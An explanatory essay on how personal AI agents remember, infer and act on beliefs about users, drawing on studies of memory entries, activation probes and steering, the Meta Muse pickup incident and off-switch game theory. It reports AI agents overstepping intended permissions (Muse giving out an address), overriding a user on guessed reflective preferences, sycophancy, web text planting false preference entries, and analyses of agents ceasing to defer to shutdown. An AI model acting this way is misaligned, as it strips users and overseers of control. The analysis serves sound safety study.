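Dash and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's memory entries are mostly faithful, and report that 84% are grounded in what the user had said. But the 84% is the average share of an entry's words that also appeared in the user's history. That history included earlier memory entries, which ChatGPT had written, so an entry could score well by repeating an older one. The average was 63% when entries were compared with the user's messages in the same conversation, and 47% when they were compared with the triggering message alone.

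Word matching can miss good paraphrases, so the team also had GPT-4o rate from 1 to 5 how well each entry followed from the full history. It gave 77% of entries a 4 or 5, meaning that the user had said it directly or the entry paraphrased something they had said. It classed another 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. In one weakly supported case, somebody had asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT had written "User likes Nirvana." Two of the researchers checked a sample of 50 and usually agreed with the ratings.

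Both methods compare an entry with a transcript, and nobody asked the participants whether the entries were right. Even a high score therefore does not show that the user endorses the entry. Joan said she was trying to sleep more, so an entry recording that would score 5 out of 5, even if she had given up in April or had never imagined that the agent would use the remark to decide on her dinner invitations.

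Over eight weeks in 2025, Sun and colleagues ran a field test on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They gave 1,775 active users access to a written summary of their tastes, in three editable boxes covering recent interests, long-standing likes and long-standing dislikes. GPT-4o-mini wrote each summary from the user's film ratings. Three researchers checked a sample of 100 summaries and found that 98% matched the underlying data.

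The users were much less satisfied. Those who edited their summaries kept fewer than half of the sentences about long-standing dislikes, but left nearly two-thirds of the sentences about long-standing likes unchanged. One summary listed films with Michael J. Fox, Michael Keaton or Michael Moore as disliked, and the user removed everyone except Moore. Another user's summary matched their ratings, but they explained that the ratings did not reflect their own taste because they often watched films with others and rated them afterwards.

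Only 216 people, or 12%, edited anything. The rest may have agreed with the text, not cared, or never opened the page, so the lack of edits is weak evidence that they agreed. The same is true when a principal leaves her memory entries unchanged.

The trial also provides little evidence on whether editing improves a system's behaviour, because the system used the edits in the next version of the summary but not in its recommendations. People who edited once went on to view 226% more films than non-editors, even after adjusting for earlier activity. But users chose whether to edit and there was no control group, so film enthusiasts may simply have edited more and viewed more films.

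Sun and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that a wrong summary can be useful if correcting it makes people think about what they like. They compared how four participants described their tastes before and after the trial, and most became more specific. That is a small sample, and the 26 people who completed the final survey saw limited use for the summaries. Still, if Joan has no settled view about free evenings, reading a wrong summary might help her form one.

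### Which inferences people accept, and for whose use

People also object to some entries that are true. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that extracts observations from a person's ChatGPT history and draws inferences from them, with links back to the messages involved. Nearly all of the 18 regular ChatGPT users who tried it rated 12 inferences about themselves. They picked six, and the tool picked the six it scored as most sensitive among the rest.

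Participants judged 77% of the 215 inferences accurate, and most were more curious than upset. Average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, though 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them (1.74 on average) than with intrusive ones they expected (3.17). One woman did not dispute the inference that she might be socially isolated, but she was disturbed that the tool could work it out from her chats.

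Participants saw little use in the system knowing 23 of the 166 accurate inferences. One agreed with a description of how she planned things but could not see why ChatGPT would need it. Participants did not want the tool to bring up 15 of the accurate inferences, including one related to gender identity. False inferences often came from text unrelated to the user's own life, such as a pasted job description.

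These complaints call for different remedies. People wanted to correct false inferences. They often accepted a true but private one if they could restrict who used it, and they wanted inferences tied to one task to expire when it ended. Monteiro and colleagues observe that consumer products tend to offer a single opt-out instead. If the agent is right that late dinners tire Joan, a delete button would be too blunt. She might want the agent to keep that conclusion for planning her mornings but never use it to refuse a friend.

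Acceptance also depended on who would use the inference. Comfort averaged 3.75 when the AI platform would use it to improve later conversations, 2.58 when advertisers would use it to target ads, and 2.34 when third-party tools would use it to act on the person's behalf. Participants objected most to inferences about relationships, even when only the platform would use them. They felt that they had chosen to deal with the platform but not with anyone else.

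Joan's agent belongs to a company she chose, which should make her more comfortable, but it also acts on what it infers, and participants wanted to approve such actions one at a time. Each survey question combined one recipient with one use, so the results can't show which consideration would matter more for a personal agent. About half of the participants also found the idea of tools that take actions too abstract to distinguish from advertising. All 18 lived in the United States and most knew AI well, so the ranking of recipients is more trustworthy than the exact scores.

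### A readable entry with an unreadable effect

Suppose Joan finds the entry "Prefers short, simple answers", agrees with it and keeps it. Even though the entry is true, it can harm her in a way she could not detect by reading it.

In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested five inexpensive models on 100 everyday questions about topics such as health, money and safety. In one scenario, the assistant remembers that the user has a petrol generator and an attached garage. After a storm, the user asks where to put the generator out of the rain. A good answer has to mention carbon monoxide, even though the user didn't ask about it. Each scenario has two or three critical items like this, which would protect the user or change the decision.

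The models answered every question twice, once with only the background facts in memory and once with the line about short answers added. This method, called counterfactual replay, changes one factor between two runs of the same case so that the difference can be attributed to that factor. Two other models judged the answers, and an item counted as missing only if both marked it absent.

The extra line made all five models omit critical items more often. The share of answers missing one rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the worst case, and from between 4% and 9% to between 12% and 27% for the other four. Depending on the model, 78% to 96% of these incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Every sentence in such an answer can be true, so a user who checks each one will find nothing wrong.

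Most of the additional misses came from shortening the answers. Gemini's median answer shrank from 482 words to 38. Across all five models, answers written with a cue about the user missed a critical item 14 percentage points more often than answers without one, but the difference was only 3 points at the same length. A short answer can still be safe. With the preference saved, Gemini once answered the generator question in 23 words and still told the user to keep the generator at least 20 feet from the house.

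The entry also affected choices that depend on the user's own priorities, such as whether to take the train or fly with two young children. With neutral memory, the models almost always laid out the trade-off. With the preference for brevity saved, Gemini picked an option without laying out the trade-off in 38% of answers, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did the same in 33%.

A model can write an entry of this kind after a single remark. In another test, the user mentioned being anxious and hopeless with numbers during an unrelated chat, such as one about organising a garage. Four models recorded this as a trait in at least 99% of cases, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 78%. The effect on later answers was modest, and only DeepSeek showed a clear difference from the same chat without the remark. Outside text, such as a web page the user asks an assistant to summarise, can also lead the assistant to save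 an entry that looks like the user's own preference.

Cahyono tried two repairs under heavier pressure, where the assistant remembered that the user was anxious and liked short answers, and the user also asked it to keep things simple. One repair was an instruction never to leave out information that could change the decision, and to say if any details were missing. In the other, the model first listed one to three points that the user had to know, using only the question and the background facts. It then saw the preferences and traits and wrote a simple answer that had to include those points.

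| Answers missing a critical item | Neutral memory | Heavier pressure | With the instruction | Essential points first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 68% | 58% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 47% | 31% | 19% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 37% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 26% | 26% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 23% | 13% | 10% |

The instruction mainly made the models signal their omissions. Unsignalled gaps fell to between 2% and 8% of answers, but much of the content was still missing. Listing the essential points first required one extra call to the model, but it reduced unsignalled gaps to 5% or less and restored more of the content in four of the five models. No model returned to its neutral level.

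It is still unclear whether these omissions harm anyone. In a test where GPT-6 Luna played the user and made a plan from each answer, about a fifth of the plans were harmful or uninformed when the memory was neutral, and the share barely rose when the memory included a preference for short answers. But GPT-6 Luna can use its own knowledge to fill gaps that a person who has never heard of the danger would miss. AI models also wrote and checked the scenarios, without review by subject experts. Stronger models may well leave out less.

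Joan could run a replay herself by switching memory off and asking again, but only if she suspected that something was missing. The two-step repair doesn't depend on her suspicion, and an agent could use something similar before it acts. It would first list what matters about the invitation, perhaps that Thursday is the friend's birthday, and then look at the entry about sleep.

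## Reading the agent's beliefs about its user from inside the network

The agent's assumptions about Joan when it turned down the dinner may differ from its memory entries about her. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a stored preference can have no effect on a decision. The agent can also act on conclusions it never stored. Monteiro and colleagues want interfaces to separate what a system has seen about a user from what it has concluded, but a memory page can't show a conclusion that exists only while the model is answering.

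Joan could ask the agent what it assumes about her, but models often leave such assumptions out of their explanations. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) told Claude that its user was a well-known AI researcher, another public figure or an ordinary person. When told the user was one of the researchers, Claude was on average slightly less confident that it would act as it had said, and it graded answers slightly more harshly. Yet in its reasoning, Claude mentioned recognising the user in fewer than 1% of the 14,066 trials the team checked.

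Other researchers have therefore tried to read these assumptions, which they often call beliefs, from the network's activations. Here, a belief is only an internal state that accompanies a certain way of treating the user, and it may be false.

### Probes and steering, step by step

At each layer of a language model, the activations for every token (a word or part of a word) form a list of several thousand numbers, h. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from these numbers. To train one that detects exhaustion, a researcher would:

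1. collect conversations and label each one by whether the user was exhausted;
2. run the model on each conversation and record h at a fixed point, often the last token before the reply;
3. fit a weight for each number in h, so that the weighted sum is high for exhausted users and low for the others;
4. test the result on conversations left out of the training, and then apply it to new ones.

The readout for a new conversation is

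p = σ(w · h + b)

where w holds the weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1 that serves as a probability. Suppose h had only two numbers, and Joan's messages produced h = (2, 1). With w = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5, the sum is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and p is about 0.82.

Activation steering changes h while the model is running:

h' = h + αv

Here v is a direction associated with the property, and α sets how far to push the activation along it. Researchers often use the probe's weights as v, or subtract the average activation for rested users from the average for exhausted ones. With v = (1, 0) and α = −2, Joan's activation becomes (0, 1) and p falls to about 0.18. The arithmetic guarantees this fall, so the useful evidence is whether the agent now accepts the dinner.

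### A dashboard for users

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a prototype chatbot with these tools built in. It ran on LLaMa2Chat-13B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. A panel beside the chat showed the model's current estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence percentage. Earlier papers had proposed such a display, but none had tested how users would react to it.

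The team had no real conversations with reliable labels, so it had language models role-play 13,900 conversations with users of assigned types. To read a user's age, the software appended the words "I think the age of this user is" to the conversation and recorded the activation at the last token. On role-played conversations not used in training, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the attribute.

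Users could also pin an attribute, for example by setting their gender to male, and TalkTuner would then steer the model to write a new answer. To test this, Chen's team asked the model 30 questions per attribute and steered it in opposite directions. GPT-4 could tell which answer was meant for which kind of user in 93% to 100% of cases. In one alarming case, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the team set the user's status to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

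Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, then used TalkTuner to plan a party outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns, the panel matched their reported age, gender and education 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, it was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). One man had not mentioned his gender when the panel labeled him female and the chatbot suggested dresses. The panel was wrong about his gender but accurately showed how the model represented him, which matters more for an audit.

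The controls let participants discover unequal treatment for themselves. One man asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the chatbot cut it to eight days when he set his status to low. A woman said it made her sad that she got better answers after setting her gender to male. Participants strongly wanted to see the panel (6.1 out of 7 on average), though five called it uncomfortable and seven worried about privacy. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to whether the panel was right about them. This is a little worrying, because a correct guess at someone's age is little evidence that the advice is good.

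Few researchers have followed this up for ordinary users. The survey *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) lists three interfaces to a model's internals for lay people, and only TalkTuner displays information about the user. The other two display the chatbot's own traits. One of them, from *Neural Transparency* (2025), shows people designing a chatbot how it is likely to behave before they talk to it.

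### What the model assumes the user is looking for

Age and gender reveal little about what a person wants from a conversation. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, studied LLMs' assumptions that are more closely related to what the user wants, such as whether they are seeking reassurance or information. They suspected that such assumptions cause social sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what users have done instead of assessing it honestly.

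The first step was to prompt a model to score the user from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions, including validation-seeking, emotional support and whether the user is right. When someone wrote that a boyfriend had deleted all their photos, GPT-4o scored validation-seeking at 0.8. The larger models' scores agreed only moderately with human annotators' scores, with an AUC of about 0.72. AUC is the chance that a random positive case is scored above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

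A model's description of its assumptions may have little to do with how it produces its answers, so the team trained 63 probes to predict the scores from the activations of two Llama models. The probes separated high scores from low ones with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.85 on the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.72 to 0.81 on the 8-billion-parameter model. In many cases, though, the scores came from a different model. A probe that predicts GPT-4o's scores for a user from Llama's activations may be detecting something any good reader would notice in the message rather than an assumption Llama acts on.

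Steering is a more direct test of this. The team added each probe's direction to the model's activations at strengths from −4 to 4 and rated the answers for sycophancy on a five-point scale. Strengthening assumptions such as "the user wants emotional support" made the answers more validating, while strengthening "the user wants information" made them less so. This trend was consistent for nearly all probes. Steering also had a small, mostly consistent effect on whether the model challenged a user's flawed premise.

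Contrary to the team's prediction, steering the model to assume that the user wanted objectivity made its answers vaguer, possibly because objectivity went together with withholding an opinion. A direction can therefore have effects that its name doesn't suggest. Steering also did little to stop models from agreeing with factual errors, perhaps because it can't supply knowledge that a model lacks.

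Still, changing the assumptions worked better than targeting sycophancy directly. Probes trained on sycophancy also reduced it, but they cut a general measure of answer quality by more than half, while the assumption probes cut it by about 10% at most. Cheng and colleagues take this as evidence that the assumptions help to produce the sycophancy, but they add that some other internal state may be the cause, or that the probe directions may capture features of the wording.

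The team also looked for the source of these assumptions by having people judge questions that implicitly sought validation. When the question was for another person, 94% thought the asker wanted comfort or reassurance, but only 58% would primarily expect that kind of response from an AI. Cheng and colleagues conclude that models trained on human conversation have learned the wrong expectations. But 58% is still a majority, and what people expect of an AI may differ from what they want.

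### Rewriting the inferred user

Cheng's team fitted its probe directions only for reading but also used them for steering. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a compact internal state for both purposes. They used three open models of seven or eight billion parameters and about 58,000 texts from ordinary conversations and adversarial prompts.

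First, the model read a conversation and answered multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, including income, emotional state and trust in AI. Its answers, averaged over several wordings and orders of the options, served as the labels, so nobody had to know the truth about the user.

They then took two copies of the model. The first copy read the conversation, and a small map, A, compressed its activation h into 128 numbers, u = Ah. The second copy saw only a question about the user, and a second map, B, added the 128 numbers to its activation, giving h + Bu. Training adjusted only A and B, until the second copy answered as the model had after reading the conversation. Because the second copy never saw the conversation, anything specific it got right about the user had to come through those 128 numbers.

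To edit a belief, the team computed the average u for each group of users, for example those the model inferred to be low-income and those it inferred to be middle-income, and subtracted the middle-income average from the low-income one. With this difference written as Δu, the steering formula becomes h' = h + αBΔu. The team then asked the questions again and counted how often the answer flipped. For comparison, they also steered with directions computed from the raw activations and with random directions.

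| Model | Distilled state | Raw activations | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The edits were imprecise. In Llama, changing one attribute also flipped the answers about other attributes 37% of the time, so an auditor who made the agent treat Joan as rested might also change how it represents her income or politics. Most of the evidence comes from the model's answers to questions about the user, which are close to what the maps were trained to reproduce. But Holmov and colleagues give examples of edits that changed a story or a film recommendation, and they found that changing the intentions a model attributes to its user can change whether it refuses a request.

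Their paper also gives a reason to distrust probes trained on artificial conversations. The team trained some probes on prompts that began with statements such as "I don't have much money." These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts, using a measure that combines precision and recall. On natural conversations, where chance was about 0.34, they scored between 0.39 and 0.43, while probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7. TalkTuner's role-played conversations were less crude than one-line declarations, but probes trained on them may have had some of the same weakness.

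Much of what the models inferred was the same for every user. The three models represented the average user as a European man with a middle income, no politics and neutral emotions, but had confidence only in the inference that he meant no harm. When Joan's messages reveal little about her, her agent may fall back on a similar default, which no memory entry would record.

### Information present and information used

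A probe can correctly predict a user's traits without detecting any belief the model holds about the user. Viegas (2024), who worked on the TalkTuner study, gave the example of a user who writes "I own a Rolls-Royce". The probe predicts that the user is wealthy, but it may be detecting the car's name rather than a conclusion the model has drawn about the user.

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested whether a probe could detect what a person wants from a reply, rather than just which words they used. Both messages in each pair end with the same words, in which someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse. In one opening the person says they are proud of it, and in the other they ask for blunt criticism. Kwon trained the probe on some phrasings of these openings and tested it on others. A classifier given only which words occurred scored 0.48, no better than chance.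 The probe scored 1.00, while a probe trained on shuffled labels never scored above 0.56 at the same layer. The activations therefore contained information about what the person wanted from the reply.

The model often failed to act on this information. Qwen2.5-3B gave unsolicited feedback to about a third of the people who only wanted recognition. When Kwon steered it along a direction related to the probe's, the share of replies that respected the wish rose from 65% to 98%. Three of the six models in the main comparison had this gap, and the other three already respected the wish at least 82% of the time. Joan's agent might likewise have the information that she was looking forward to the dinner and decline anyway. It might also represent her as exhausted but decline for an unrelated reason.

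Causal edits answer part of this objection. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) requires a readout to pass two tests. First, the readout must match the model's "revealed belief", which researchers infer from the model's answers to questions that depend on who the user is. For example, if the model names an office in Tokyo when asked where to renew a driving licence, they infer that it believes the user lives in Japan. Second, changing the model's internal state must change those answers.

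The team trained a second language model to answer questions about the first one's activations. In real conversations, its readouts of the user's gender matched the first model's revealed belief 73% of the time but the user's actual gender only 61% of the time, so they tracked the model more closely than the user. A single middle layer was often enough for this kind of readout, but reliable steering required all the layers.

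Other studies also find that a direction that reads a belief well can be poor at changing it. Chen's team had to train separate probes for steering because the ones that read best steered less well. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared a range of directions while holding side effects on unrelated text constant. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference between averages than the best direction for probing was. Kwon, however, failed to steer with that difference at the layer where the probe was most accurate, but succeeded with the probe's weights at a later layer. An auditor therefore has to search for a direction that works, and failure to find one may only mean that the search was inadequate.

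Removing a signal comes closer to what Joan wants to know. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) found an internal signal in five models that tracked how far demographic cues shifted recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87. Removing it often suppressed a cue's influence better than telling the model to ignore demographics. Whether removal could suppress one cue's influence without affecting the others depended heavily on the model and the attribute.

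Someone with access to Joan's agent could likewise remove the signal for exhaustion and replay Wednesday's decision. If the agent then accepted the invitation, but still declined when they removed a random signal of the same size instead, that would be good evidence that the belief had mattered. If the agent declined even without the exhaustion signal, the result would be harder to interpret, because the belief might have played no part or the agent might have had a second reason that was enough on its own.

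### From age to a reflective preference

All of this depends on labels, which are harder to get the more the property resembles what Joan's agent claimed about her. TalkTuner's participants could state their age. Kwon wrote most of the messages and so knew what each sender was supposed to want. But nobody can label conversations by the users' reflective preferences, because nobody knows what those are.

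*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest towards modelling a person's values. Its system infers a profile of 32 numbers from someone's answers to the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, politics and trust. It then converts the profile into a steering vector so that a Llama model answers other questions as that person would. For people the system had not seen in training, the steered model's position on the main axis of values correlated with their own at 0.73. By choosing which questions to ask, the system could keep 94% of the benefit with 6% of the questionnaire. But its labels are survey answers given on one occasion, and some people might have answered differently after more thought. Joan's views on religion and immigration would also be a poor guide to whether she should go out on Thursday.

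Holmov's method could get around the missing labels by using the model's answers in place of the truth. A researcher could ask the agent what each user would want on reflection and train a readout on its replies. The readout could show whether the agent had predicted Joan's deeper wishes before it declined or had only followed an instruction to protect users' rest, but not whether the prediction was correct. The question might even create the belief, because a model that must choose between "dinner" and "rest" will pick one whether or not it had represented the matter before. Holmov and colleagues acknowledge that the beliefs they extract may depend on how they ask.

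Steering the agent on the basis of such a readout would be risky. Kwon found that the steering strength that best restored the model's respect for people's unstated wishes could also make it override an explicit request.

### Who can open the network

Only someone who can run the model and record its activations can use these methods. Cheng's team could ask GPT-4o and Gemini for their assumptions but had to train its probes on Llama, because OpenAI and Google do not publish those models' weights. Results from an open model are also only a rough guide to a closed one. Holmov's team translated user states from one model to another, which required activations from both. The second model's belief changed to match the first's in 53% to 54% of the cases where they had disagreed, against 30% for a random translation.

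Vendors have access to their models' activations, and at least one has used it to examine what its model assumed about users. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6 before release. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to choose in advance which attributes to look for.

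An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions indicated that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. The descriptions also contain many false details, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the conversation. Their general themes are more reliable, especially when they recur over several tokens. A description of Joan as tired, repeated throughout her messages, would deserve more attention than a single claim that she had slept four hours.

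Joan could see such a readout only if the vendor produced it and showed it to her. She would have to trust the vendor to report it honestly and, if it used probes, to choose the attributes that mattered. Holmov and colleagues warn that people could use the same readouts to profile users. A vendor that built Joan a dashboard might also start storing conclusions about her that would otherwise disappear once the agent replied.

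## How an agent should treat a correction

Suppose Joan learns from a memory page or a readout that her agent thinks late dinners wear her out, and she tells it that it is wrong. The agent has to work out exactly what she is correcting and how much weight to give the correction. If it changes too little, it will turn down the next dinner too, but if it changes too much, it could plan her evenings for years around one irritated remark.

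### What is in dispute

Joan could be objecting to any of five things, and each calls for a different change.

| What she disputes | What she might say | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| A stored fact | "My first meeting is at ten, not eight." | The entry, any copies of it, and whatever the agent concluded from it |
| An inference | "I moved those meetings because of a train strike." | The conclusion, with her reason kept beside the evidence |
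| The scope of a permission | "I let you answer invitations, not turn down my friends." | The permission, for all similar cases |
| A single action | "Tell him I'm coming after all." | That action, and nothing else unless she says so |
| The way it predicts her reflective preferences | "Stop deciding what I'd want if I thought about it." | Every decision that rests on such a prediction |

Deleting a wrong inference is rarely enough, because the agent may draw it again, so it also needs Joan's explanation. When she reverses a single action, the agent may generalize too far from it. For example, she may want to go to this dinner because it is her friend's birthday.

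OpenAI addresses this in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), under the 29 October 2026 version, models should not treat a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. Models should also keep what the user said separate from their own conclusions, and should not claim to have deleted or forgotten something unless they know they have.

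The last row of the table fits Joan best. She may agree with everything the agent believes about her sleep and still object to its acting on a guess about what she would want after reflection. Correcting the entry about sleep would not address that objection. She might accept a narrower rule that lets the agent tell her its guess but not act on it.

### The Muse pickup

A dispute about the scope of a permission arose within weeks of Muse's launch. In September 2026 Matt Robb of Toronto, who was selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace, asked Muse to handle the enquiries. Sood (2026) reports in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Muse agreed a price with a buyer, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup, and that Robb learned of this only afterwards. He was away at the time, although Muse's message had suggested that he was at home. The buyer waited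 outside for about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard.

EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that Robb had given Muse his building's address as the pickup location and had chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages so that replies could go out without a fresh prompt. He assumed that Muse would still ask before accepting an offer or inviting anyone over. When he reviewed the activity with Meta, he learned that the standing permission covered a reply template containing his address. David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, said the company's review had found "no breach of privacy controls".

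Singleton and Robb could both be right. Muse stayed within the permission as the software recorded it, but Robb had meant to give a narrower one. In Meta's defence, Robb had supplied the address for pickups, and an agent that asked about every message would be little help in selling a keyboard. A friend handling the sale might also have arranged a pickup, but would probably have checked that Robb would be home. The Model Spec draws the line sensibly in one example, where an agent with standing permission to pay bills pays them automatically but asks first if the payee's bank details have changed. By the same reasoning, an agent with permission to answer enquiries would check with the seller before a stranger set off for their home.

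Robb then told Muse not to agree to any more pickups without checking with him. The effect of that instruction depends on how the software stores it. If it is saved as a memory entry, the model may or may not use it during the next sale. If it is attached to the permission as a condition, Muse would be unable to send a message agreeing to a pickup until Robb approved it, in this sale or any later one. According to Robb, Meta intends to make the permission prompt clearer. That should help future sellers say what they mean, but it doesn't determine how the software handles a correction made after permission is given.

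### What agents learn from being corrected

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an agent gains from complaints. Its system, PAHF, keeps short written notes about each user. When a request is ambiguous, the system looks for a relevant note and asks one question if it finds none. Then it acts, and if the user objects, it rewrites the most similar note or adds a new one. In the paper's running example, Kate tells the agent she likes Coke. When it brings her one while she is sleepy, she explains that she prefers tea at those times. Later she switches to coffee and has to correct the agent again.

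The team compared PAHF with three simpler agents. One had no memory, one could ask beforehand but not learn from complaints, and one could learn from complaints but not ask. In one experiment, 40 simulated users asked a household robot to fetch or put away objects. In the other, 20 simulated users shopped online. Each agent learned the users' preferences and was then tested without further help. The team then changed the preferences, let the agents learn again, and tested them again.

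| Success rate | Household, original preferences | Household, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Asks beforehand only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Learns from complaints only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household test, once preferences had changed, the agent that could only ask questions before acting did worse than the agent with no memory at all. It had written confident notes, so the requests no longer looked ambiguous and it stopped asking. The shopping test showed no such drop, but agents that learned from complaints did better there too. Liang and colleagues also prove more generally that if a person's preferences change K times and her requests are otherwise clear, an agent that updates after the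 first complaint makes at most K mistakes. An agent that doesn't learn from complaints can keep making mistakes for as long as it is in use.

Both the experiments and the proof assume an ideal critic. The simulated users noticed every mistake and described it truthfully, but real people may do neither. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHF has no method for handling mistaken or inconsistent feedback.

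An agent can remove too much when it applies a correction, even a truthful one. One agent's notes on a user, Avery, listed herbal tea as the favourite drink, with iced tea as the exception when Avery was thirsty. Avery then announced a switch from herbal tea to coffee, and the summary the agent used for the next request mentioned only coffee. Avery had said the preferences had completely flipped, so the iced tea exception may also have been out of date, but the agent didn't ask.

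### When a confident agent stops listening

An agent that serves real people must allow that they may be wrong, and this can lead it to overrule them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard analysis. In its model, a robot is uncertain how good an action would be for a human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for her to let it proceed or switch it off. The robot's only goal is to benefit her.

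If the person always judges correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse for the robot than its other options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot then has no reason to resist being switched off, because she would switch it off only if the action were bad for her. But if she sometimes makes mistakes, the robot may do better without waiting for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

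Their model uses bell curves, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends it to any beliefs and any kind of human error. A version with only two possible values is enough to show where the agent stops listening. Suppose an action is worth +1 to Joan if she would want it on reflection and −1 if she would not, while doing nothing is worth 0. The agent thinks she would want it with probability p, and Joan judges it wrongly with probability e. The expected values are

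acting: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

deferring: p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e

The second line is the good actions that Joan approves minus the bad ones she approves by mistake. Deferring beats acting when p − e > 2p − 1, which simplifies to p < 1 − e. Deferring beats doing nothing when p > e.

Let p = 0.95 and e = 0.1, and imagine 1,000 decisions. The agent expects 950 of the actions to be good, so taking all 1,000 would score 950 − 50 = 900. If it asks Joan each time, she approves 855 good actions and 5 bad ones, for a score of 850. She refuses the other 140, 95 of them by mistake. So after Joan refuses an action, the agent still puts the chance that she would want it at 68%, and by its own reckoning it should go ahead.

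The agent stops asking at the same threshold where it would start overriding the answer. Once its estimate p is above 1 − e, no single refusal can bring it below one half, and an answer is worth waiting for only if it could change what the agent does. A second refusal would cut the 68% to about 19% if Joan's errors were independent. But if she is repeating herself, or has been in a bad mood all evening, a second refusal adds little evidence.

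This is a particular problem for reflective preferences, because the agent is claiming that Joan's first reaction differs from what she would conclude after thinking, which gives it a reason to set e high. With e at 0.3, it stops deferring to her when it is 70% sure, and with e at 0.5 it learns nothing from her answers. An agent with a low opinion of her judgement could therefore ignore her without being very confident about what she wants. Higher stakes make the agent defer more. If the loss from a bad action were 10 instead of 1, an agent with e at 0.1 would defer until it was about 99% sure.

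### Fully updated deference

An article on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, extends this argument to what it calls the "problem of fully updated deference". If an agent defers to a person only because her reactions are evidence about her wishes, it will stop deferring once it has learned all it expects to learn from them. Suppose Joan's agent was already certain that she would complain on Thursday, whether or not the evening at home had been good for her. Her complaint would then not change p.

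Hadfield-Menell and colleagues anticipated part of this. In their game, the human's decision about whether to switch the robot off is its only source of information about what she wants. They note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself. A personal agent has such sources in Joan's inbox, her calendar and years of conversation.

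Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that people want an off switch for the cases in which the agent's model is wrong. This is a reply to the objection that an agent which really has learned everything would be right to go ahead, since the action is good for Joan. In his example, the agent has a 10% chance of carrying a sign error that makes it assign +54 to an outcome worth -50 to the human. That outcome comes up in half of those cases, so the average loss is 2.5, which exceeds 2, the most the human can gain from the game. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty agent expects no benefit from obeying it. The 95% figure in Joan's case has the same weakness, because it is the agent's own estimate and whatever fault led to the wrong decision may have inflated it.

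Guarantees of obedience exist, but they depend on demanding conditions. *Human Control* (2023) proves that this kind of value-learning agent will shut down when the human asks, if certain conditions hold. These include that she never asks needlessly and that the agent knows what she has observed. The first could fail if Joan asks needlessly because she is tired and irritable, and the second if she knows that Thursday is her friend's birthday and the agent doesn't.

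### Vetoes and their price

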